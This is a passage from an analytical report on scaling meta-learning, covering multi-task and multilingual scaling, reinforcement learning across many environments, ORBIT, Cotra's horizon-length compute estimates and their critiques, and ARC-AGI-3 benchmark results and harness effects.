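| 10 times | 1.7 times | 0.53 times | 5.3 times | 9.3 times |

Compute therefore rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of languages. Training four separate models, each on its own share of the languages, would take four times the compute of training one of them. Training a single model on all the languages takes about 4% less compute than training the four, but the errors in the fit could easily be larger than that saving. The single model is also 1.4 times as large as each separate model, so it needs 1.4 times as much compute per token after training, though it replaces all four and can translate between all the languages.

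The near-proportional increase makes sense if most of what a model has to learn about a language, such as its vocabulary, is specific to that language. In the analysis by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the total number of examples needed also becomes proportional to the number of tasks once learning the shared features takes only a small fraction of them.

The law assumes that fresh text never runs out, but the collection has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and only 770 million of Swahili. A model that needed 10 billion tokens per language would go through the Swahili text 13 times. The law also describes what it takes to maintain performance on the languages in the training mixture, not how quickly the model would learn a new one. As a result about multi-task training, it bears only indirectly on learning to learn.

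### Interference between tasks

Tasks interfere when training on one makes the model worse at another. Suppose the gradient for a certain weight is 1 on French text and −3 on Chinese text. Lowering the weight would help with French, while raising it would help with Chinese. The average gradient is −1, so the update raises the weight, and the loss on French goes up. Extra parameters help because they give the network more room to store the two languages in different weights.

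Longpre and colleagues measured interference between languages by comparing models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained on one. The monolingual model trained on 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needed 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss, 42 billion of them in the original language, would score zero, meaning that the second language made no difference. A bilingual model that needed 105 billion would score −0.5.

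Pairs of languages that share a writing system had an average score of −0.23, and pairs that don't had −0.39, so the typical pair interfered in both groups. Related languages often helped each other, as Spanish and Portuguese did. Across all pairs, though, there was almost no correlation between how much one language helped another and how much it was helped in return. Most of the scores are estimates from a statistical model, because training a network for every pair would have taken too much compute.

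The average pair of languages interferes, even though languages reduce one another's need for data under the scaling law. The results differ because the pair experiments held the network at 2 billion parameters, so their scores combine the benefit of shared knowledge with the harm from limited capacity, while the scaling law separates the two. Consistent with this, interference was milder in larger models, and pairs that already helped each other did so slightly more. Some of the extra compute that breadth requires may therefore result from using models that are too small.

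### Reinforcement learning on more environments

After pretraining, developers train many language models further by reinforcement learning, increasingly in large collections of environments. The word "environment" can mean a program that generates sorting problems, each with one question and one answer, or a simulated shop with dozens of tools. Zhang and colleagues would call an environment new only if its rules of interaction are new, so by their definition some of the additions below are closer to new tasks.

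In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments of the simpler kind by hand, including sudoku, integration and finding a route through a network. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems at a chosen difficulty and checks the answers. Training starts at the lowest difficulty. Once the model solves 90% of the hardest current problems in an environment, that environment adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest.

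To isolate the effect of variety, they trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments when they were trained on more environments. A single environment can already generate endless problems, so the improvement can't have come from having more data.

The training settings were the same for every set, but this holds compute only approximately fixed. The training algorithm discards any problem on which all of the model's attempts get the same score and draws new ones until it has a full batch, so a set with more such problems takes more attempts per update. The 50 test environments came from the same 400, so they test generalisation to new puzzles by the same designers.

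A second experiment tested more distant transfer. It started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems. About 1,100 further GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six standard tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old problems instead raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The wider family gave a larger gain with less than a third of the compute, but it also had new problems and adjustable difficulty, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone.

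The adjustable difficulty matters a lot when there are many environments. After 400 training steps, the highest level the models had reached ranged from 0 to 12 across 256 environments. Zeng and colleagues also trained the same models with difficulty drawn evenly from 0 to 20 in every environment. This range included every level the adaptive runs had used, but it gave worse results. Using the same difficulty setting for every task wastes more compute in a wide family, as the Adaptive Agents Team found with uniform sampling in XLand.

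In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed number of problems among environments. One group of runs used 20,000 problems from a single environment, in which the model writes a function that fits some examples. The other group used 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others, in which the model predicts a function's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a test fail.

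The model trained on four environments did clearly better on mathematics, which neither model had practised, than the model trained on one. On coding problems it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. Only the model trained on one environment overfitted to easy problems. Both models had the same number of training problems and were compared at the same number of training steps, so the extra variety needed little or no additional compute, unless it led to longer answers.

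Training on the mix of four also led to better mathematics results than training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and to more coding problems solved within ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues then increased the real problems from 25,000 to 81,000, but this was much less useful, and performance still levelled off early.

They found interference here too, between easy and hard problems. When they mixed difficulties evenly, the easy problems dominated training, and the model improved less on the rest. Training only on medium-difficulty problems gave better results on medium and hard tests than training only on easy problems.

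### Environments with tools

More elaborate environments show a less regular pattern. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 85 environments that simulate services in areas such as travel and finance, with 842 tools in total. Each environment has a database that changes when the agent acts. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, using 50, 75 or all 85 environments. Scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase, but more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85.

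Xu and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that later environments overlap with earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller second gain even if every environment were equally useful. Compute also complicates the comparison. If the smaller sets had the full set's ratio of about 30 training conversations per environment, the runs with more environments also had more data and more training.

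Comparisons between collections show that the raw count means little. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on each of three collections. The last column is the average over four tool-use benchmarks.

| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | Multi-turn tool use | Real tool servers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.3 | 5.2 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 42.3 | 6.2 | 28.7 |
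| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 51.9 | 9.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 33.4 |

The collection with the most environments left the model slightly worse on average than no training, and the smallest collection gave the best results. This suggests that the quality of the environments and tasks can matter more than a sixfold difference in number. It doesn't mean that fewer environments are better, because each team also used its own training method, and Xu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

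Companies work on a larger scale. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training agents with more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts. It said that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining itself. In one comparison, reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks improved results on several tool-use benchmarks, while training only in code and search environments did not. DeepSeek did not publish runs that varied the number of environments while keeping compute the same, so its results support using varied environments but don't show whether 1,800 work better than 200.

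Building environments also takes labour. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write theirs, but without human help the results too often had ambiguous instructions or unreliable checkers. Xu and colleagues automated the work by having one model write the code and another test it, with repeated corrections. The bottleneck may now be shifting from engineers' time to checking that generated environments really differ.

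### ORBIT and learning within a conversation

All of these studies train a model to solve each problem well on the first attempt. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains language models to improve from one attempt to the next. Its method, ORBIT, is close to RL², but it starts with a pretrained language model and uses the conversation text as memory. Each lifetime consists of three episodes of one game with the same hidden details, such as the secret word in Hangman. The reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds. Points scored within a game don't count, because games with large scores would otherwise dominate training. GRPO updates the weights by comparing four lifetimes.

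The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. The test games were a maze, in which the model sees only the squares next to it, and Mastermind, in which it must work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. Each episode allowed only nine moves in the maze or three guesses in Mastermind.

On the same five games, Lin and colleagues compared ORBIT with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward depended on a single episode. The table gives the percentage of third episodes in which Qwen3-8B succeeded.

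| Test game | No further training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 45 | 55 |
| Mastermind | 27 | 21 | 59 |

With ORBIT, the success rate rose with each episode in both games, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it levelled off or fell. In Mastermind, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse than before training. The difference in the maze is less certain, because each test used 256 mazes and chance alone could account for several points.

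Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced most of the improvement in maze exploration. After failing the first episode, the model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in the second episode before training, 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after ORBIT. ORBIT's larger advantage in Mastermind suggests that it mainly improved the use of earlier feedback, though there is no similar breakdown for that game.

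The amount of play may differ between the two methods. An ORBIT lifetime contains three episodes, so with equal numbers of lifetimes and updates, ORBIT would get up to three times as much play. More play for ordinary training might have narrowed the gap in the maze. Unequal play is a less convincing explanation for the gap in Mastermind, where ordinary training had made the model worse.

Larger models gained more. Success in the third episode rose steadily across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, while success in the first episode improved little and sometimes fell with the largest model. This may be because larger models use the first episode more for exploration. On average over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a far larger OpenAI model from December 2025, at its high reasoning setting. However, GPT-5.2 had no special training for this format. In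 the comparison of sizes, Lin and colleagues report the version of each model that did best in third episodes during training. Because they chose these versions using the test games, the results look somewhat better than they would on a third new game.

The training ran for only 100 updates of 64 lifetimes each, with at most 32,768 tokens per lifetime. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that gives at most about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, including the compute for playing the games. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model of this size. The meta-learning stage therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

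This is some of the strongest evidence that a little explicit meta-learning can help a lot after broad pretraining, but it is not evidence that five games are a wide enough family. The model had very likely already read about mazes and Mastermind, so the games were new only to the meta-learning stage. Mastermind also closely resembles Wordle, one of the training games, which gives similar feedback on guesses at a hidden word. Lin and colleagues did not vary the number of training games, though they name this as a natural next step.

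### How many environments would be enough

Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to AI developers, argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that a company could get a broadly capable agent simply by adding environments. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, and training on much more text made a lot of that fine-tuning unnecessary. Mechanize expects the same to happen in reinforcement learning once developers train on thousands of varied environments.

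Mechanize's estimate of the scale needed starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years to do them all. Mechanize then assumes that reinforcement learning should use as much compute as the pretraining of a leading model, which is about 1,000 times more than R1's reinforcement learning used. If the amount of work grows in proportion, the tasks would take a person roughly 10,000 years.

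Mechanize has a commercial interest in a large number, though that doesn't make the number wrong. The more serious problem is that the calculation only estimates how many tasks it would take to use up a given amount of compute. The claim that models would generalise broadly at that point rests on the analogy with GPT-3. The calculation also leaves the number of environments open. Ten thousand years of tasks could mean 1,000 environments with ten years of work in each, or a million with less than four days in each, and these would probably train very different models.

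Others see the demand for environments as evidence of a weakness in the models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if models were close to learning on the job as people do, developers would have little reason to teach them in advance to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He thinks people are valuable workers partly because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He suggested that developers choose environments that resemble the benchmarks they want their models to do well on, which would make the models look more general than they are.

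Versions of both views appear in statements from 2026. Zhang and colleagues agree that current agents' performance often collapses when the rules change, but treat this as a reason to build more environments. Lin and colleagues note that language models usually need explicit training on code to get good at it, and that they rarely improve through use once deployed. They propose training the ability to learn, using a small number of games.

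Skill-by-skill training can be worth paying for even if a model generalises well, just as a bank trains new graduates in its own software because this is faster than leaving them to work it out. A better test of generalisation is whether adding training environments improves performance on ones the model has never seen. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, it did as the number of environments rose from 16 to 256, which counts against the view that each environment teaches only its own skill. But those environments were puzzles with checkable answers, and a sixteenfold increase is weak evidence about the value of adding the next few thousand.

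Estimating how many environments would be enough would require training models with the same compute on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, then testing each model in environments built by a different team. Without such a test, a developer whose model fails in a new environment can't tell whether it needed more variety, more training or a better way of learning from its mistakes.

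## The argument that human-like learning needs far more compute

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra estimated the training compute for a transformative model from human abilities and how evolution produced them, rather than by counting environments. A transformative model is one that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Her median estimate rises to $10^{38}$ FLOP if training has to test the model's abilities over months or years of experience, compared with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for GPT-3, which was also from 2020.

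### Cotra's premises

Her argument for the high estimates runs as follows:

1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.
2. Optimisers that people write by hand, such as gradient descent, learn much less efficiently than people and are unlikely to catch up soon. Producing an efficient learner will therefore probably take meta-learning.
3. Evolution selected people and other animals for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years. It may take about as much experience to tell which of two similar models learns better, so the effective horizon of the meta-learning problem may be that long.

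In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, so a horizon of years instead of seconds raises the total enormously. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one subjective second to several years plausible.

She based the size of the model on the brain. She estimated that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many per subjective second. With a typical network design, that implies about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then divided the possible horizons into three ranges.

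| Horizon | Range | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |

The remaining 35% covers other methods of estimation, such as the computation in one human lifetime, and a 10% chance that the true requirement exceeds all her estimates. All three rows assume the same size of model, so the horizon accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. (Epoch AI's summary of the draft gives slightly different medians of $10^{32}$, $3 \times 10^{34}$ and $10^{37}$.)

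Cotra's long-horizon estimate uses the length of a generation only as a guide to how long each test of a learner has to last. She does not claim that training would have to repeat all the computation in evolution. She estimates that amount separately, at about $10^{41}$ FLOP, and gives only a 10% probability that training would require that much.

She also sketches what such training might look like. Many copies of an agent would compete and cooperate in a wide variety of rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The task family would be very broad as well as slow to give feedback, but the formula accounts only for the slow feedback.

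### Whether the model has to learn like a person

Cotra considered two ways a model might speed up growth tenfold. It could take over a large share of jobs, but it would have to learn each job about as quickly as a new employee does. Or it could speed up research so much that major new technologies arrived within a couple of years. People could not keep up with research at that pace, so the model would have to master unfamiliar ideas with little help. In both cases it would face problems that its training data had not fully covered.

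She also thought that without this ability, networks with short training horizons could probably still automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. For example, developers could train a language model on general text, fine-tune it on transcripts of customer-service calls, and then improve it with ratings from customers. Although a call lasts several minutes, much of the training would go into producing sensible English, and for that the model gets feedback at nearly every word.

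In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra largely gave up the premise. She thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Programming suits short-horizon training because the internet holds a great deal of code and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it. She still expected models to learn new skills efficiently one day, but only after inefficiently trained coding models had sped up AI research.

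Readers of the update pointed out that AI research also needs compute for experiments, so automating the researchers' work might not multiply progress. They added that automated research might use up the easy improvements to network designs and loss functions without finding a much better way of learning.

If Cotra's revision is right, the world could change a great deal before any machine learns like a person. But the revision does not lower the compute that human-like learning would take.

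### Whether gradient descent learns too slowly

Professional players of StarCraft and Dota 2 typically train for a few years. By Cotra's figures, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system on 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more data-efficient over decades of use, so Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write an algorithm as data-efficient as people.

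Such comparisons depend on what counts as data. One commenter on her 2022 update estimated that a person takes in about $10^{15}$ bits by age 30, nearly all of it sensory, with about $10^{10}$ bits coming from language and similar material. If a token carries at most 20 bits, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contain at most $6 \times 10^{12}$ bits. By these estimates, GPT-3 was trained on up to 600 times as much language as a person takes in by that age, but less than a hundredth as much total data.

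This is a fair objection to the claim that people learn efficiently from scratch. It matters less for meta-learning, which concerns how quickly someone learns a new task after all their earlier experience. An adult who has never seen StarCraft still learns it from far less play than AlphaStar needed.

Some critics also pointed to EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as evidence that gradient descent can match people without meta-learning. Cotra replied that EfficientZero spent those two hours learning how each game works, such as that the paddle moves left and right and that touching an enemy is fatal. It then chose its moves by searching ahead. A person would need perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to learn the same things.

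She named two results that would count as better evidence. One was a model that trained on several video games and then learned a new one decently within a few hours. The other was a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Gradient descent therefore seems to learn slowly, but it is less clear that fast learning needs a separate, long-horizon stage of training. Language models acquire some ability to learn from their prompts just by predicting text, with feedback at every token. Cotra did not think this was the kind of learning her argument required, because a few translated sentences in a prompt only show the model which of its existing skills to use.

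### What evolution implies about the horizon

Many animals can learn tasks their ancestors never faced. Dogs, for example, learn over months to guide blind people or find drugs. Cotra took this as a sign that evolution selected for learning in general over hundreds of millions of generations. She called a horizon of about one generation a "naive" default and gave several reasons why the true horizon could be much shorter.

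Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, accepted that the argument has some force but did not find it very convincing. He suggested that someone in 1900 could have argued similarly that people would not soon understand efficient flight or learn to control an aeroplane, since evolution had needed so long to produce birds, yet engineers solved both problems quickly. He also suspected that repeated references to millions of generations made the argument look stronger than it was. Cotra had given 75% probability to the hypotheses that require long training or major new ideas, and Kokotajlo thought she should have moved some of it to those that require less compute.

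The comparison with flight works best if learning has simple principles that engineers can discover. Cotra's doubts about hand-written optimisers are a partial answer to it, since researchers have looked for better ones for decades. Kokotajlo added in her favour that networks that learn inefficiently take more compute to train, so a transformative model that arrives soon probably has to learn efficiently, even if transformative models in general do not.

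The length of a generation is also a questionable guide to the horizon because evolution could not test learning directly. It could select only for survival and reproduction, which also depend on strength, disease and luck. An engineer can give a model an unfamiliar task, let it practise for an hour and measure how much it has learned. Cotra makes a similar point in arguing that training should need less computation than evolution did, because artificial environments can give much cleaner tests than nature.

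Short tests may still miss part of what makes people good learners. Someone who masters a profession over several years has to remember what happened months before, notice their own weaknesses and decide what to practise next. Two models that do equally well after an hour of learning could differ greatly after a year.

The size of the human genome can be used to estimate how much of a learner's design needs such long tests. The genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, including information unrelated to learning. If a model needed only one parameter per byte, rather than $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters in total, Cotra's formula would require about 30,000 times fewer horizons. Even with a horizon averaging about five years, she gets a median of $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

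Cotra gave this hypothesis a probability of 10%. Nobody knows how to build a network in which so few parameters control so much computation, and gradient descent might not be able to train one. A weaker form of the hypothesis could also hold, in which the network is of ordinary size but needs only about that many long-horizon examples. She found this version more plausible, but thought that if it were true, researchers would have had better results from meta-learning. By the same reasoning, a model that learns new video games as well as people do would have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020, and nobody had trained one.

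### Short training for long tasks

A model might learn to handle long tasks without much long-horizon training. Cotra describes several ways this could happen:

- People could reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth.
- A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision. Developers could then train it to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a system for chess and other board games, learns from its own searches in a similar way.
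- Skills from short problems could carry over to long ones. A network that has learned the rules of addition from numbers of many lengths may be able to add much longer numbers too.
- The agent might need to act only at the start of a task. The rest of the horizon would then use only the compute needed to simulate the consequences, which is probably less than the agent would use.

Another possibility is that the long-horizon part of a problem is simple. Suppose a simulated robot has to learn to walk, which involves many joints but gives feedback at every step. It also has to learn that walking left brings a reward after 10,000 steps. If walking takes $N$ examples and choosing a direction takes $M$, the average horizon is

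$$\frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^4}{N + M}.$$

With a million examples of walking and ten of choosing a direction, this comes to about 1.1 steps. With 10,000 examples of choosing a direction, it rises to about 100.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same kind of argument about language models. Most of a model's training could consist of predicting text, which has a very short horizon. Fine-tuning the model on the long-horizon task developers care about could then take negligible additional compute, so the average horizon would stay short.

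This works only if the long-horizon share is small enough. If 1% of the training examples had a one-month horizon, they would add about seven hours to the average, putting the whole problem in Cotra's medium range. If one in a million did, they would add less than three seconds. Cotra at first found it more intuitive that long-horizon training would dominate, but ended up very uncertain.

Shah assigned probabilities of 30% to a short horizon, 40% to a medium one and 10% to a long one, while Kokotajlo assigned 50%, 20% and 10%. Kokotajlo argued that the brain seems to have a horizon of about a second, because it updates constantly. Shah replied that the horizon is a property of the task, not of the learning method. His reply fits Cotra's definition better, because a brain can change every second without getting useful information every second about whether its long-term plans are good.

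The experiment by Lin and colleagues in the previous section supports Shah's view for short games. Their meta-learning stage used less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute and clearly improved how well the models learned from earlier attempts. But each attempt took only a few moves or guesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills that take people months to learn.

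### Horizon length in scaling studies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that if long horizons multiplied the compute needed for training, the effect should already appear in machine-learning papers, above all in scaling laws. In his view, anyone who bases a forecast on horizon length has to show that it already helps predict how training goes.

Cannell considered two things the idea might refer to, infrequent rewards and meta-learning. He thought infrequent rewards were no fundamental obstacle, because brains and advanced networks also learn from much more frequent signals, such as the difference between what they expect to see and what they see. He argued that developers can leave out meta-learning if it takes too much compute, so having the option can only speed up progress.

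Hilton and colleagues tested for an effect of the horizon and found one, although it can be hard to see at short horizons. Scaling laws for text prediction would not reveal this effect, because the model gets feedback at every token. The lack of a horizon term in those laws is therefore little evidence about tasks with slow feedback.

Leaving out meta-learning works only if a model can become good enough without it, which conflicts with Cotra's premises. Still, Cannell has a point about the burden of proof, because experiments have shown that long horizons can slow training, but not that a model needs horizons of months or years to learn like a person.

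### Learning a new video game in an hour

Cotra's argument has one consequence that researchers can test on a much smaller scale. For a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, her formula gives, with the values in section 3,

$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The model would need about 65 billion horizons of one hour each, or more than seven million years of play.

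Cotra based the model's size on a comparison with animals. A mouse brain has about $10^{12}$ synapses, from which she estimated that it performs about $10^{12}$ FLOP per second. She assumed the model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than the equivalent of a mouse's, and settled on a tenth of the mouse's computation.

At $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, the training would have cost about $230 million in 2020, which she rounded to $200 million. She thought nobody had done it because a model that learns video games is not worth that much.

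As section 3 noted, the formula printed in her report has $10^{11}$ instead of $3 \times 10^9$ in the last factor, which is probably a mistake. As printed, the formula would give about $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would cost about $3.9 billion.

The estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the games. Cotra's impression was that game-playing agents used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, so including the games might double the total.

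DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) used about a ten-thousandth of this training compute and learned new tasks within minutes, but only in XLand. Cotra's formula ignores width, so it gives the same result for a model that learns new tasks in one simulated world as for a model of the same size and horizon that learns any video game. Width may therefore explain part of the gap between the Adaptive Agent's training compute and her estimate.

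Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. This is almost exactly Cotra's figure, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't test that figure. Most of GPT-4's training compute was used to predict text, whereas Cotra's model would have used all of its compute to practice learning new games.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar, abstract games that tests the ability itself more closely. The games are turn-based, and the player has to explore each one to discover its goal. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, says people find the games easy. It keeps some of them hidden so that models cannot memorise them.

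When the benchmark was released, the best AI score was 0.50%. The Decoder reported that all the leading models that month scored below 1%. Training on vast amounts of text, and then with the reinforcement learning methods of the time, had evidently not taught them to learn new games as people do.

Scores then rose very quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This result used the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

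GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The fair comparison is therefore with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, although many news reports used the 99.9% figure.

The harness effect is large for GPT-5.6 as well as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes that tripled GPT-5.6's score. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available during later moves, and the other compacted older material when the record became too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

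The harness makes so much difference because a language model with fixed weights has to keep whatever it learns during a game in its memory. A harness that discards the model's reasoning after each move also discards part of what the model has learned. In this sense the harness is part of the learner, much as the hidden state is in RL². A score with a good harness may give a better picture of the whole system, while the Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models from different companies.

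François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, had rejected the idea that scores at release were low only because of missing harnesses and a basic prompt. In his view, general intelligence means solving any new task independently, without special training for a wide range of tasks. The Decoder quotes him arguing that a general system should handle the games as ordinary people do.

GPT-6 Astra also appears to learn efficiently. In ARC Prize's tests, it used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The article gives these figures while discussing the 99.9% score, so they probably come from the runs with the Provider Adapter.

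This is much closer to the evidence Cotra asked for in 2022 than earlier results were. A model met games it had not seen and learned many of them quickly. But it is not a clean test of her compute estimate, for several reasons:

- OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-6 Astra. Even if it did, most of that compute probably went into language, programming and other skills, and nobody could say how much the ability to learn games required.
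- Cotra imagined training directly on many games, with a useful signal after each hour. A language model arrives at a new game with broad knowledge from text and other training, which may do much of the work.
- The ARC-AGI-3 games may take less learning than the ones she had in mind. Its organisers note, as Live Science reports, that these closed and predictable puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

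The same article reports that independent researchers attributed the record scores to heavy optimisation of prompts. This is hard to judge without details of the training and the prompts. But even the Standard result is far above anything a model achieved six months earlier. It is strong evidence against the idea that current methods cannot learn unfamiliar games quickly, but almost no evidence about whether the training took more or less than $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

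### Later revisions of the forecast

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022, partly because she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. She also put significant weight on a new hypothesis, that the total compute needed would be about what it takes to scale a GPT-style language model to roughly the size of the brain. This hypothesis assumes a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her earlier short-horizon case. It allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining, as long as that stage needs far less data.

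She did not lower her estimate of the compute needed for meta-learning. In the two years since her first report, she had seen little evidence that models could learn to learn long, difficult tasks with less compute than she had expected. She shortened her timeline mainly because she no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability.

The Chinchilla study, published in 2022, also affects her figures. It found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas she used its 0.8th power. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb based on that study, a model of $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters would need about nine times as many examples as her constants give. The video-game estimate hardly changes, because at $3 \times 10^9$ parameters the two rules give almost the same number, 60 billion under the rule of thumb and 65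 billion under hers.

One reader objected that a better scaling law should reduce the compute needed for training, since developers could keep using the old one. That is true if the goal is a given level of performance, but Cotra fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, and a model of fixed size needs more data under the new law.

Cotra also corrected her estimate of computing prices, concluding that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. The video-game model would then have cost closer to $20 million than $200 million. This weakens her explanation for why nobody had trained one, although $20 million was still a lot to spend on a model with little commercial value.

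The February 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's original dates to algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data suggested about 200%. Over six years, the first rate reduces the compute needed for a given result about fivefold, and the second about 700-fold. Nobody has measured whether the faster rate applies to meta-learning. If it does, the video-game model would need only about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP with the algorithms of 2026.

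The retrospective also argues that all three of Cotra's horizon ranges were probably wrong. It concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short because measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, show that models can already complete many tasks that take people hours. It says a horizon of years seems too long because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year.

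The first of these conclusions confuses two quantities. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience a model needs in training to get one useful signal. As Shah's argument suggests, a model trained almost entirely on short-horizon text prediction could still complete tasks that take people hours. METR's results therefore do not rule out a short training horizon, and may even be evidence for one.

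According to the retrospective, the choice of horizon had little effect on the forecast. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Shah found a larger effect in his own version of the model. When he put all the probability on short horizons, the median date moved about ten years earlier, to 2041, though he had also changed some other inputs.

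Even a very large difference in the compute required can have a small effect on a forecast date, because the compute available for training grows so fast. According to the retrospective, Cotra expected available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. A horizon of one year instead of 32 seconds multiplies the compute requirement by a million. Available compute takes about 11 years to grow that much at the slower rate and about six at the faster rate.
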